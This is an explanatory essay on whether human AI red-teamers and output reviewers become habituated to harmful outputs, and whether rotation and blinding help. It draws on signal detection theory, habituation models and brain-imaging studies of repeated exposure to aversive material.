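# Do AI red-teamers become habituated to harmful outputs, and do rotation and blinding keep them detecting serious harms?

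## Red-teaming, habituation and the ways a serious harm can be missed

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful outputs, then recording and grading them. The term comes from the US military, which had some of its own people play the enemy in war games, and the colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies took it from them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all use red teams, and what the teams find can lead a company to retrain a model, add filters or delay a release.

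AI red-teamers read a lot of vile material. Humans and other animals respond less to things they encounter repeatedly, so there is a worry that a reviewer who has read a thousand violent outputs will not recognise the one that should stop a release. Two possible safeguards are moving reviewers around (rotation) and hiding certain information from them (blinding). Whether the worry is justified, and whether the safeguards work, depends on why a reviewer misses a harm.

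### What a red-teamer does

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), a red-teamer takes on the persona of an adversary, such as a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invents a way that person might get round the model's safeguards, and evaluates the output for harm. The persona can also be innocent, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) add that after obtaining something disturbing, the red-teamer documents it, judges how harmful it could be, and starts again. They call this "interactional labor" because the worker helps to create the distressing text.

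Some evaluators mark each output as safe or unsafe, while many use a graded score card, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. Here, a serious harm is an output in the most severe grade of the team's scheme, which the reviewer must escalate, meaning pass to someone with the authority to act. A reviewer is anyone who grades outputs, including a red-teamer who grades their own finds.

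Much of the evidence on exposure comes from content moderation, the nearest comparison, but moderators read what other people have posted, while red-teamers elicit the material themselves, often while thinking as the person who would want it. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study that included sessions with 11 human red-teamers, participants were more reluctant to push towards worse content when they wrote their persona in the first person. Such reluctance can leave a harm undiscovered, and measures of grading accuracy won't count it because they cover only outputs that someone has elicited.

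The two jobs also differ in how much harmful material people see. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators often screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day. According to Ofcom, Anthropic collected nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers over eight months, an average of about 120 each. The 50 outside experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI spent between 10 and 40 hours on it. Full-time red-teamers presumably see far more than these crowdworkers and experts did, but how much more is unclear.

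In practice, red-teaming and content moderation overlap. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming, and found that red-teamers often had to label large volumes of unsettling output as training data. One called the labelling repetitive and mentally exhausting. Findings about moderators probably apply better to labelling than to inventing attacks on a model. Automation may make red-teaming more like moderation, since a tool that writes the attacks can still leave people to read the results.

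### Names for what exposure does

Five terms recur in this literature, and writers often use one where they mean another.

Habituation is a decline in response that results from repeated stimulation and not from tired senses or muscles. This paraphrases a 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, which *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain experiments, adopts. Desensitization is a looser term for a reduced emotional response to distressing material after repeated exposure, whatever the mechanism. Psychic numbing, a term associated with the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and his writing on Hiroshima, is the withdrawal of feeling or attention from overwhelming suffering or threat, by individuals or whole societies.

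Fatigue is a loss of performance that comes from sustained effort and that rest should reverse. Secondary trauma means symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress in people exposed to traumatic events only indirectly, often through their work. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, includes repeated work-related exposure among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder.

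All five are easy to confuse because they can develop over the same months of work, and several can make a reviewer read something dreadful without reacting. Researchers in various fields have also called habituation "adaptation", "extinction" and even "fatigue". But the terms lead to different predictions. For example, a night's sleep should help a tired reviewer and do little for a traumatised one. Trauma might also make a reviewer flag too much, since the symptoms that red-teamers report include hypervigilance.

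None of the five is itself a grading error. A reviewer can stop reacting emotionally to harmful outputs and still grade them correctly, and being calmer may help some people. Ofcom worries most about people with minimal experience, who it warns "may miss or misjudge harmful content". A study of exposure has to separate what reviewers learn from it from how much it dulls their reactions.

### Four failures

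A serious harm can get past a reviewer in at least four ways.

The reviewer may read the output and miss the harm, which could be a coded phrase or one dangerous step in a long, otherwise ordinary answer. One red-teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that harmful content had become "more subtle and implicit".

A reviewer may also notice a serious harm but rate it too low. This failure follows most directly from the theory that repeated exposure dulls feeling. Research in moral psychology reviewed in *Morality in the anthropocene* offers some support. People who repeatedly encounter the same information about a wrongdoing later judge it less unethical than a wrongdoing that is new to them.

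A reviewer can also miss a serious harm through a lapse in attention, looking over the text and clicking "not serious" without really judging it. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the decline in detection as time on a monitoring task increases.

Finally, the reviewer may grade the output correctly, but the warning may go no further. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that, on the fifth day of testing, their boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another said leaders ordered a halt to attacks that had exposed a flaw the defenders could not fix. Experts told Ofcom that firms in a hurry to deploy sometimes don't act on the results at all.

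A case from early 2026, involving the review of users' chats rather than red-teaming, shows how hard this last failure can be to classify. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Months later Van Rootselaar became the suspect in the killing of eight people in British Columbia.

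O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time. She added that it had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. This could mean that the case was graded too low, or that staff raised a concern and the organisation did not pass it on. Either way, the harm was already visible, and more alert reviewers might have changed nothing.

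Radiologists have sorted their mistakes along similar lines for decades. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* puts perceptual errors, where the radiologist fails to see something that is visible in retrospect, at 60–80% of the total. In the other 20–40%, the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged or misreported its significance. In *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) regrouped an earlier set of cases and classed 70% as failures of detection, 13% as misjudged significance and none as poor communication.

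I don't expect those proportions to hold for red-teaming, because a radiologist searches a large image for a faint shadow, whereas a red-teamer has usually just asked the model for the harmful output and knows where to look. Misgrading and failed escalation therefore probably account for a larger share of misses in red-teaming than in radiology. Someone reviewing a batch of other people's outputs is closer to the radiologist's position.

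### Sensitivity and criterion

If a team's reviewers catch fewer serious harms than they did a year ago, the decline alone doesn't show why. The team can use signal detection theory to find out. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence.

We can model a reviewer's impression of how harmful each output is as a score on a single scale. Serious outputs tend to score higher than the rest, but scores vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, or d-prime (d′), is the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. The reviewer calls an output serious if its score is above a threshold, called the criterion (c). Here c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so zero is neutral and a positive value is stricter.

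Both numbers can be worked out from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of serious outputs that the reviewer flags as serious, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other outputs that the reviewer flags wrongly:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

In a hypothetical queue of 10,000 outputs, 100 are serious harms, a prevalence of 1%. The table shows what happens when a reviewer who starts with a d-prime of 2 and a neutral criterion changes in one respect.

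| Reviewer | d′ | c | Serious outputs caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84 | about 1,570 |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 69 | about 660 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69 | about 3,050 |

The stricter reviewer and the less sensitive one miss the same number of serious harms and differ only in their false alarms, which fall by more than half for the stricter reviewer and nearly double for the less sensitive one. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that neglecting this point has held back vigilance research, because many studies recorded only the falling detection rate and attributed it to failing attention. They also warn that if false alarms start close to zero, they have no room to fall, and a stricter criterion can't be distinguished from lost sensitivity. The problem is worse for a red team that records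 only its confirmed serious finds, because it has no count of false alarms at all.

The two problems also need different remedies. A reviewer whose bar has crept up can still tell the outputs apart, so clearer instructions, reference examples or feedback might bring the bar back down. The hit rate would then return to 84%, with 1,570 false alarms as before. Lowering the bar is a poor fix for lost sensitivity, because a reviewer with a d-prime of 1 would raise about 4,950 false alarms at an 84% hit rate, flagging half of all the harmless or less harmful outputs in the queue. That reviewer needs rest, a change of work, more time per item or a second reviewer, depending on why the sensitivity fell.

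Desensitization could produce either pattern. If exposure makes every output feel milder by the same amount while the reviewer's threshold stays the same, the figures change just as they would under a stricter criterion. If exposure dulls reactions to the worst outputs more than to the rest, the two groups seem closer in severity and sensitivity falls. Lapses make the cause still harder to identify. A reviewer who passes 18% of the queue without reading it, and is otherwise unchanged, also catches 69 serious outputs, with about 1,290 false alarms, and the formulas would show this as partly a stricter criterion and partly lower sensitivity.

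When serious harms are this rare, a reviewer who only wants to minimise total errors should set a very strict threshold for flagging an output. With a d-prime of 2, that reviewer would catch only about 10 of the 100 serious outputs and raise around five false alarms. Overall accuracy would be very high, but it is the wrong target wherever missing a serious harm is much worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

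### Rotation, blinding and what the evidence has to answer

Rotation means moving reviewers between tasks, harm types or roles on a schedule that may run within a day or over months. It can combine a rest from the work, a change of material and less total exposure to the worst content. If a trial found a benefit, researchers would still have to establish which of these produced it.

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a reviewer, such as an earlier grade or the identity of the model. It does not reduce exposure to harmful outputs, so any benefit would come from preventing another person's low grade, or a model's good reputation, from lowering the reviewer's own grade. Blinding can also remove information the reviewer needs. Iannessi and colleagues describe blinded reviews in cancer trials where radiologists who lacked information from the treating hospital mistook well-known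 benign liver lesions for possible metastases. A reviewer who sees an output without the conversation that led to it could make a similar mistake.

The first remaining question is whether repeated exposure to harmful outputs makes reviewers worse at detecting or grading serious ones, and if so, whether it lowers their sensitivity or raises their criterion. The second is whether rotation or blinding preserves the hit rate on serious harms without causing more false alarms or losing more context than a team could accept. No known study has measured how red-teamers' accuracy changes with exposure, so for now the answers have to come from theory and from related kinds of work.

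## What theories of habituation and numbing predict

Most of what psychologists know about habituation comes from simple reflexes in animals. A cat that hears a bell may turn its head towards the sound, but it turns less and less if the bell keeps ringing. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn to the bell again. Davis and Egger explain in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* that tired ears or muscles can't account for the weakening response. The bell still sets off the same electrical activity in the early stages of the cat's hearing, and a different stimulus can still make the cat turn its head fully, so the change happens somewhere between hearing and responding.

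### The standard properties

In 1966 Thompson and Spencer reviewed experiments on habituation and listed nine regular features. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, that some habituation lasts. According to Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019, *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*), researchers broadly accept the list but disagree about what explains these features.

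The table applies the main features of habituation to a reviewer. "Response" means the reviewer's emotional reaction to an output or the attention they give it, not the grade they assign. All the predictions are extrapolations from much simpler cases.

| Feature of habituation | Prediction for a reviewer | Prediction for a rotation schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The response falls with repetition, usually exponentially, and then levels off | The first outputs of a kind dull the reaction most | A move late in a long batch comes after most of the decline |
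| The response recovers, at least partly, when the stimulus stops | Reactions return after time away | A break may do as much as a change of task |
| The decline gets faster after repeated rounds of exposure and recovery | A veteran's reactions fade sooner in each session than a newcomer's | Reviewers who return to an old harm type lose their fresh reactions quickly |
| More frequent stimulation produces a faster decline | A queue full of harmful outputs dulls reactions faster than a mixed one | Mixing in harmless work slows the decline |
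| Intense stimuli produce less decline, and sometimes none | The worst outputs may still shock when milder ones no longer do | Rotation has less to restore for the worst outputs |
| Habituation spreads to similar stimuli | Reading threats dulls reactions to other threats | Moves should be between dissimilar harm types |
| A different stimulus revives the response, but less each time | An unusual output briefly makes familiar ones vivid again | Variety helps, but the same change of work loses its effect |
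| Some of the decline can last for hours, days or weeks | Reactions start lower at the beginning of a shift | Rotation over weeks has something to restore |

The finding about intense stimuli seems only partly reassuring, even though serious harms should often be the outputs that continue to shock reviewers. Davis and Egger describe startle experiments in which responses to strong stimuli took longer to fall during the repetitions. But when the experimenters later gave all the animals the same stimulus, the ones that had received strong stimuli responded less than the others. A reviewer might therefore react strongly to appalling outputs all week and still come to react less to moderately bad ones.

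Spacing produced a similar reversal. Closely spaced stimuli reduced the response faster at the time, but widely spaced ones left a larger reduction on a later test. Spreading the same number of disturbing outputs over a longer period might therefore leave more lasting habituation. However, the gaps in these experiments were between single stimuli, so the result may not apply to gaps of weeks.

The case for rotating reviewers between harm types depends heavily on how far habituation spreads. In the typical experiment an animal meets an identical stimulus repeatedly, but a reviewer rarely reads the same output twice, so habituation would be of little concern if it didn't spread from one threat to another. Moving someone from threats to weapons instructions can therefore help only if habituation spreads among threats but not to everything unpleasant. How far habituation to harmful text spreads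 is unclear.

Stimulation that continues after a response has stopped falling can still slow the later recovery. This effect, which the table omits, matters for exposure limits because a reviewer whose reactions seem to have stopped weakening by mid-morning could still be adding to the time they will need to recover.

### A worked example of decline and recovery

The following numbers are invented to show how the first two features combine. Let a reviewer's response to the first output be 1, and let it fall towards a floor of 0.4 with a constant of 50 outputs. After n outputs the response is

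R(n) = 0.4 + 0.6 e^(−n/50)

This gives 0.62 after 50 outputs, 0.48 after 100 and 0.41 after 200.

During a break, the response climbs back towards 1 with a constant of 60 minutes. If it stood at R₀ when the break began, then after t minutes it is

R(t) = 1 − (1 − R₀) e^(−t/60)

If a reviewer's response has fallen to 0.48 when they stop, it rises to about 0.60 after a 15-minute break and 0.81 after an hour. It recovers almost completely overnight.

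The short break has little effect. The reviewer's response is back to 0.48 after another 44 outputs. Taking the break halfway through a batch of 100 raises the average response over the batch only from 0.66 without a break to 0.69.

Rotation over weeks has no benefit in this example, because a reviewer who has done the job for a year starts each morning at almost the same level as a newcomer. It can help only if habituation also has a long-term component. Suppose each working day lowered the next day's starting level by 1%, and nights and weekends did not restore it. After 60 working days, or about three months, the reviewer would start at 0.55. Rotation could then help if time on other work reversed the loss. Comparing reviewers' responses at the start of a shift, early and late in their time on the job, would help show whether this long-term component exists.

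### Dual-process theory

Repetition sometimes makes a response stronger before it gets weaker. *Habituation* (Groves and Thompson, 1970) proposes that this happens because two processes develop independently in the nervous system. Habituation lowers the response, sensitization raises it, and the observed behaviour is the net result. The evidence came from the startle response of rats and a leg reflex in cats whose spinal cords had been cut off from the brain.

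Poon and Young (2006), in *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, summarise how researchers think habituation works. Repetition weakens transmission along the direct path from stimulus to response. The stimulus, especially if it is strong, can also excite a "state system" that sets the animal's general level of arousal. A weak stimulus mostly produces habituation, while a strong one can produce both habituation and heightened arousal.

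A new reviewer who starts on very disturbing material might therefore become jumpier at first and flag more outputs. Davis and Egger add that sensitization may wear off sooner than habituation. If so, a reviewer could return from a break calmer than they left, because the sensitization would have faded while the habituation remained.

Fear can also hide habituation. Loud noises made rats afraid of the place where they had heard them, and this fear kept their startle responses high in later sessions. When researchers reduced the fear with drugs or by damaging parts of the brain, the startle responses declined more over the long term, presumably because fear had been masking the decline. By analogy, someone who dreads opening the review queue may keep reacting strongly despite months of exposure. If better support then removed the dread, their reactions could weaken even if the exposure had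 not become worse.

The theory's weakness is that it can accommodate a response that rises, falls or stays level. Davis and Egger accept that a single measure can't separate the two processes in a whole animal. A red team that tracked only how upset its reviewers felt couldn't separate them either.

### The SOP model and the role of context

In his Sometimes Opponent Processes (SOP) model, Allan Wagner proposed that a stimulus has less effect when its representation is already active in short-term memory. That can happen because the stimulus has just occurred, or because the surroundings have led the animal to expect it.

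The model represents a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of which is inactive, in primary activity or in secondary activity. In the simplest version, the response depends only on how many elements are in primary activity. A stimulus can move elements into primary activity only from the inactive state. They then decay into secondary activity, where the stimulus can't return them to primary activity, and slowly become inactive again.

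Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated this with a brief stimulus that moved 80% of the inactive elements into primary activity. At each later time step, 10% of the primary elements decayed into secondary activity and 2% of the secondary elements became inactive. Because elements became inactive again so slowly, many were still unavailable when the stimulus returned 32 steps later, and the second response peaked at about half the height of the first. Nearly all the elements were available again by step 250. The model's time steps don't correspond to any number of minutes.

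Wagner attributed long-term habituation, which outlasts this recovery, to the context. Over many repetitions, the surroundings come to signal the stimulus, as a bell came to signal food for Pavlov's dogs. The surroundings then put some elements directly into secondary activity before the stimulus arrives, so even the first response of a new session is weak.

For a reviewer, the context might be the review software, the office or a content warning at the top of the queue. Under this model, unlike one in which recovery depends only on time, a month's leave should do little to reverse long-term habituation if the reviewer returns to the same queue in the same setting. A change of setting should restore some of the response. Reviewing harmless material in the usual setting should too, because the reviewer would gradually stop associating that setting with horrible material. Rotating people onto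 benign work in the same software could therefore be better than giving them the same amount of time off.

The animal evidence mostly supports a role for context. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) reviewed the experiments in *Context-Specific Habituation* and concluded that habituation can be specific to the place where it develops. Uribe-Bahamonde, Jorquera and Vogel (2021) report in *The Sometimes Context-Specific Habituation* that 47 of the 60 studies in that review found at least some evidence for this. Although they work with Wagner's model themselves, they call the evidence "more provocative than conclusive".

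An unfamiliar place can arouse or distract an animal, which raises its response to a stimulus whether or not it had learned to expect that stimulus in the old place. Careful experimenters therefore let the animal get used to the new place before testing it there. A reviewer who becomes more alert after joining a new team may also be reacting to the novelty, so a trial of rotation that measured only the first few days could overstate the benefit.

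### Habituation as efficient information processing

Habituation may also be useful, since it exists in animals, plants and single-celled organisms. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when something touches them. Closed leaflets reduce photosynthesis, so the plant does better if it reopens them when the touch is only rain. On this view, habituation is a way of working out that a stimulus is probably not a threat.

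That logic does not fit a reviewer's job well. Reading instructions for a poison does not physically harm the reviewer, so after hundreds of such outputs the reviewer's nervous system might reasonably treat them as safe. But the job is to judge the danger to other people. If the absence of consequences drives habituation, showing reviewers what happened after they escalated an output might slow it, though the theory only suggests this.

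Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, calculated how much information a habituating system carries about its surroundings. In their model, a receptor detects a signal and a "readout" produces the response. As the readout responds, a slow storage unit builds up and inhibits the receptor. When the same signal keeps returning, this inhibition makes the response shrink.

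In the model, the gain in information about the signal was greatest at an intermediate level of habituation. The best compromise between carrying more information and using less energy fell in the same region. The model also reproduced the main features of habituation recorded in the brain of a zebrafish larva that repeatedly saw a looming shape.

If something similar held for reviewers, moderate exposure would improve their work and only heavy exposure would worsen it, so the least experienced reviewer would be the wrong standard of comparison for a veteran. But this is a large leap from the model, in which "information" means how closely the readout tracks the strength of a signal. Grading an output also requires understanding what it says and who could use it. The result shows that a smaller response can carry more information, but not whether reviewers have an optimal level of exposure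 or what that level would be.

### Three kinds of numbing

Writers who worry about people exposed to horrors often talk about numbing instead of habituation. The word covers three separate claims.

The first is Lifton's psychic numbing. Lifton interviewed Hiroshima survivors nearly 20 years after the bombing, and he told Michigan Public (2023) that people who go through very great trauma either "close down or open out". He calls the closing down psychic numbing. For the survivors it began with one overwhelming event, so it doesn't require the gradual decline over repetitions that defines habituation. Lifton also applies the term to society. In Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he describes how people took in the fact that the hydrogen bomb could end the world and then suppressed it. They were withdrawing from a future threat that most of them had never experienced.

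Lifton's own experience of the research is closer to a red-teamer's. His first interviews left him shocked and emotionally exhausted, but within a few days he noticed that the same horrors affected him less. He believed he needed that distance to do the work. Either habituation or an effort to protect himself, deliberate or unconscious, could explain the change. In both cases, he continued a job that required close attention to what the survivors told him.

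The second claim is that each additional death may affect us less the more deaths there already are. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychophysical numbing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he uses it to help explain why people who will go to great lengths to rescue one person ignore genocide. His argument extends a principle from nineteenth-century research on the senses, that the brighter or louder something already is, the less we notice each further increase.

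Suppose that concern grew with the square root of the number of victims. A threat to 10,000 people would then feel only 100 times as bad as a threat to one, although valuing every life equally would make it 10,000 times as bad. This mistake doesn't require repeated exposure, since someone could make it on reading their first report of a massacre. Even a new reviewer who graded by feeling might therefore underrate an output that could help to kill thousands. Rotation would not correct this, but a severity scheme that counted potential victims might. Slovic argues similarly that institutions and reasoned analysis have to make up for people's failure to feel the scale of genocide.

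The third is a symptom of post-traumatic stress. People with it may lose interest in activities, feel detached from others and experience a narrower range of emotions. *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* attributes the difference between research on Hiroshima before and after Lifton's work largely to the arrival of the concepts of trauma and PTSD.

Numbing of this kind differs from ordinary habituation, even when repeated exposure at work causes it. Habituation is at least partly specific to the repeated stimulus, so a habituated reviewer should react less to violent outputs but about as much as before to a friend's bad news. A reviewer who has also become detached from friends and family may have a clinical problem, and moving to a different queue would not treat it.

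### Feeling less and detecting less

Weaker feelings need not mean worse detection, as combining the worked example with the signal detection model shows. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who had a d-prime of 2 and a neutral criterion and caught 84% of serious harms, grades entirely by feeling. Serious outputs produce an average feeling of 2 and the rest an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer flags anything above 1.

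After 100 outputs, the response has fallen to 0.48 of its original strength. If the average responses and their random variation shrink in proportion, and the reviewer lowers the threshold to match, the hit and false-alarm rates don't change. If the threshold stays at 1 instead, the hit rate drops to 47% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. If the averages shrink but the random variation doesn't, d-prime falls from 2 to 0.96, and a neutral threshold catches 68% of serious harms while wrongly flagging 32% of the rest. The theories predict the size of the response, which isn't enough to determine which of these outcomes to expect.

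Reviewers also may not rely on their emotional reactions when they grade outputs. A habituated reviewer can still understand a sentence, just as the habituated cat's auditory system still registered the bell. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues point out that emotional and sensory responses to the same stimulus may habituate differently. They also cite experiments in which people did better on perceptual tasks when the target followed the same stimulus or a related one. Reading ten coded threats in a row might therefore make the eleventh easier to spot but less upsetting.

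Slovic makes the best argument on the other side. He holds that information without feeling lacks meaning and that people won't use it in their decisions. He also cites research showing that attention strengthens emotional responses. If Slovic is right, a reviewer who feels nothing might understand an output and still not treat it as urgent. But his examples concern the public and governments deciding whether to help distant strangers, whereas a reviewer has instructions to look for harm and a written scheme for grading it.

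Emotional numbing matters more when grading relies on the reviewer's emotional reactions. Checking whether an answer contains a working recipe for a nerve agent takes knowledge of chemistry and hardly any emotion. Deciding whether abuse is "severe" or "moderate" relies much more on the reviewer's reaction, as does skimming a long queue for anything that seems wrong.

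## Brain recordings during repeated exposure to aversive material

Researchers can test part of this theory by recording people's brain activity while they look at a series of disturbing pictures. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and electroencephalography (EEG). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show where brain activity rises or falls but are too slow to show the order of events within a second. EEG measures voltages at the scalp to within thousandths of a second, but it can only roughly locate their source in the brain.

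Either method can show that a response weakens. A weaker response does not necessarily mean that people have become worse at judging what they see, and only some of the experiments asked participants to judge anything.

### Eight people and two runs of pictures

People who argue that exposure to horrors numbs the brain often cite a study of only eight healthy people, *Habituation of rostral anterior cingulate cortex to repeated emotionally salient pictures* (Phan, Liberzon and colleagues, 2003). The participants viewed two runs of aversive, neutral and blank images in a scanner. Four brain regions responded to the aversive pictures only in the first run: the rostral anterior cingulate cortex (which helps process emotion), the medial prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus (which is important for memory) and the amygdala (which helps pick out emotionally significant events).

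The evidence is strongest for the cingulate, where Phan and colleagues report a significantly larger response in the first run than in the second. For the other regions, they report activity in the first run and none in the second. This is weaker evidence, because a response that barely reaches significance in one run and barely misses it in the next will seem to have vanished even if it hardly changed.

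A study of eight people can show that a large change sometimes happens, but not how large it usually is or how many people it affects. With eight participants, a difference between two runs is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the average change is at least 0.84 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Small studies therefore tend to detect an effect only when it is very large or when chance has exaggerated it.

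Repeating the same pictures is a further problem. Someone who has already seen a photograph needs less effort to work out what it shows, so their brain may respond less even if the content is just as upsetting. To test whether people have become used to aversive material in general, an experimenter has to show them new aversive pictures at the end.

### Larger studies of the amygdala

A later study had more than 20 times as many participants. For *Early maternal care and amygdala habituation to emotional stimuli in adulthood*, Holz, Häge and colleagues (2021) scanned 172 people aged 25 whom a German research project had followed since birth. In each face trial, participants saw three fearful or angry faces, one above the other two, and pressed a button to show which of the lower faces was identical to the top one. Six blocks of faces alternated with six blocks of shapes.

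The amygdala's response fell on both sides of the brain, mostly in the last two blocks. Participants became faster at matching the faces, and their accuracy did not change. Holz and colleagues take the stable accuracy as a sign that fading attention alone does not explain the weaker response. They also think habituation is probably healthy, since it may help people adapt to stressful situations. However, stronger habituation was only weakly linked to fewer past diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

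So a brain response to threatening faces can shrink without a drop in performance. But the task was easy. *Emotion-specific amygdala habituation in treatment-referred young adults with antisocial histories* (van de Groep, Zijlmans and Marhe, 2026) used a similar task, and healthy participants got about 98% of the answers right. Accuracy that high leaves little room to detect changes in difficult judgments. Matching two identical faces also doesn't require judging how threatening they are.

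Van de Groep and colleagues focused on 98 young men in Rotterdam with histories of antisocial behaviour, whom other services had referred for treatment. Between the first and second halves of a ten-minute task, the response of the left amygdala fell in 56 of them and rose in 42. On the right it fell in 47 and rose in 50. These figures show that the decline isn't universal, but they don't establish that some people become more sensitive. The researchers counted any fall as habituation, so random measurement error alone would produce a nearly even split. Across the whole sample, including a comparison group, the response to fearful faces increased in the right insula, another region that responds to emotional material.

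Two other studies suggest that the amygdala's response recovers. In *Amygdala and fusiform gyrus temporal dynamics*, Britton, Shin and colleagues (2008) showed 16 people photographs or simple drawings of angry and neutral faces, in runs lasting just over five minutes. Within a block, the same face flashed twice a second for 24 seconds. The amygdala responded most in the first of four blocks, less in the second and third, and more again in the fourth, though this final rise was marginal on the left side. They suggest that the system may "reset" to keep a person alert to a repeated stimulus. They had not predicted a recovery, and a result from 16 people needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

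Spohrs, Bosch and colleagues (2018), in *Repeated fMRI in measuring the activation of the amygdala without habituation*, scanned 31 healthy people twice, about three weeks apart. In each three-and-a-half-minute session, participants looked at 192 sad, angry or disgusted faces. The amygdala's response was not significantly lower in the second session. A study of this size could have detected an average change of about 0.37 standard deviations, and the observed change was about 0.16.

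Spohrs and colleagues measured something different from the other amygdala studies, although their title seems to contradict them. They compared two sessions three weeks apart and didn't test whether the amygdala response fell within a session, so it could have fallen during the first and recovered before the second. Responses in the fusiform gyrus and the inferior frontal lobes, which process faces and emotional information, were lower at the second session. Spohrs and colleagues attribute this to a memory for the pictures that needn't involve consciously recognising them. If they are right, the brain can retain a trace of a picture for weeks without responding any less to its emotional significance, though one short session is very different from months of daily review.

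Photographs of faces are also mild compared with much of what red-teamers read. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, Seppälä, Putkinen and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 33 women who were afraid of snakes while an experimenter repeatedly moved a live snake towards and away from them. As the snake came closer, activity increased in the brainstem, thalamus and regions involved in attention and movement. These responses weakened over repeated exposures, so habituation can occur even when the threat is real and the fear intense.

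### Old pictures and new ones

EEG experiments have done more to distinguish getting used to one picture from getting used to a whole kind of picture. They often measure the late positive potential, a voltage over the centre and back of the head that begins about a third of a second after a picture appears. *Orienting and Emotional Perception*, a 2012 review, describes this voltage as largest for the pictures people find most arousing, whether erotic or violent. According to the review, it stays larger for emotional than for neutral pictures after many repetitions, whereas the heart-rate change that accompanies attention to something new does not.

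Mastria, Ferrari and Codispoti (2017), in *Emotional Picture Perception*, obtained usable recordings from 30 students. Each student saw a block of new pictures, then five blocks in which two pleasant, two neutral and two unpleasant pictures each appeared 50 times, then another block of new pictures. The unpleasant pictures showed mutilated bodies or people attacking each other. Students went through the sequence twice with different pictures, once just looking and once pressing a button to say whether each picture contained a vehicle.

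Over the 50 repetitions, the difference between the responses to emotional and neutral pictures shrank but did not disappear. It shrank by a similar amount whether or not the students had a task. When the students saw new pictures, the response returned to its original size. This seems reassuring for reviewers, because it suggests that people habituate to particular images and not to violence in general.

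However, that recovery is for pleasant and unpleasant pictures combined. Mastria and colleagues also publish averages for each type. Across the two viewing conditions, the gap between unpleasant and neutral pictures was about 2.1 microvolts in the first block of new pictures, 1.4 at the end of the repetitions and 1.3 in the last block of new pictures. The gap for pleasant pictures did recover, from about 1.9 to 2.5. These differences could be noise, but they could also mean that habituation to a few violent images spread to others.

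Other experiments on the late positive potential have had mixed results on whether the emotional response declines with repetition. *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components* (Schupp, Flösch and Flaisch, 2024) describes an earlier study by Codispoti and colleagues in which the response lasted through 21 repetitions. In other studies, by Ferrari and colleagues, it shrank but was still present after two sessions of 80 repetitions each.

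Schupp and colleagues then showed 16 students the same erotic, neutral and mutilation pictures 800 times each, at one picture per second. The additional response to the mutilation picture did not decline over the presentations, and the students gave the emotional pictures similar arousal ratings before and after the experiment.

The result has two weaknesses. The additional response was small throughout, and the researchers could detect it reliably in only 10 of the 16 students. They also looked for a steady trend across all 800 presentations, which could miss a sharp fall in the first dozen. When the mutilation picture was shown again immediately, the response to it was no longer distinguishable from the response to the neutral picture. This raises the possibility that near-identical outputs produce weaker reactions when they come one after another, so the order of a review queue might matter.

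### Brain responses and severity ratings

Rating how bad something is resembles grading outputs more closely than matching faces does. In *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015) showed 62 students photographs of hands in 128 trials over about 45 minutes. In half of the photographs, a device was pressing painfully on a finger. After each photograph, the students rated the pictured person's pain from 0 to 10.

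As the session went on, the painful pictures produced less additional activity in the insula, parts of the cingulate cortex and several other regions. Over the four runs, the ratings fell by an average of only 0.08 points from one run to the next, which was not statistically significant. Given how much the students varied, the true fall between the first and last runs could have been anywhere from roughly zero to half a point. A half-point fall would matter only for outputs close to the boundary between two grades.

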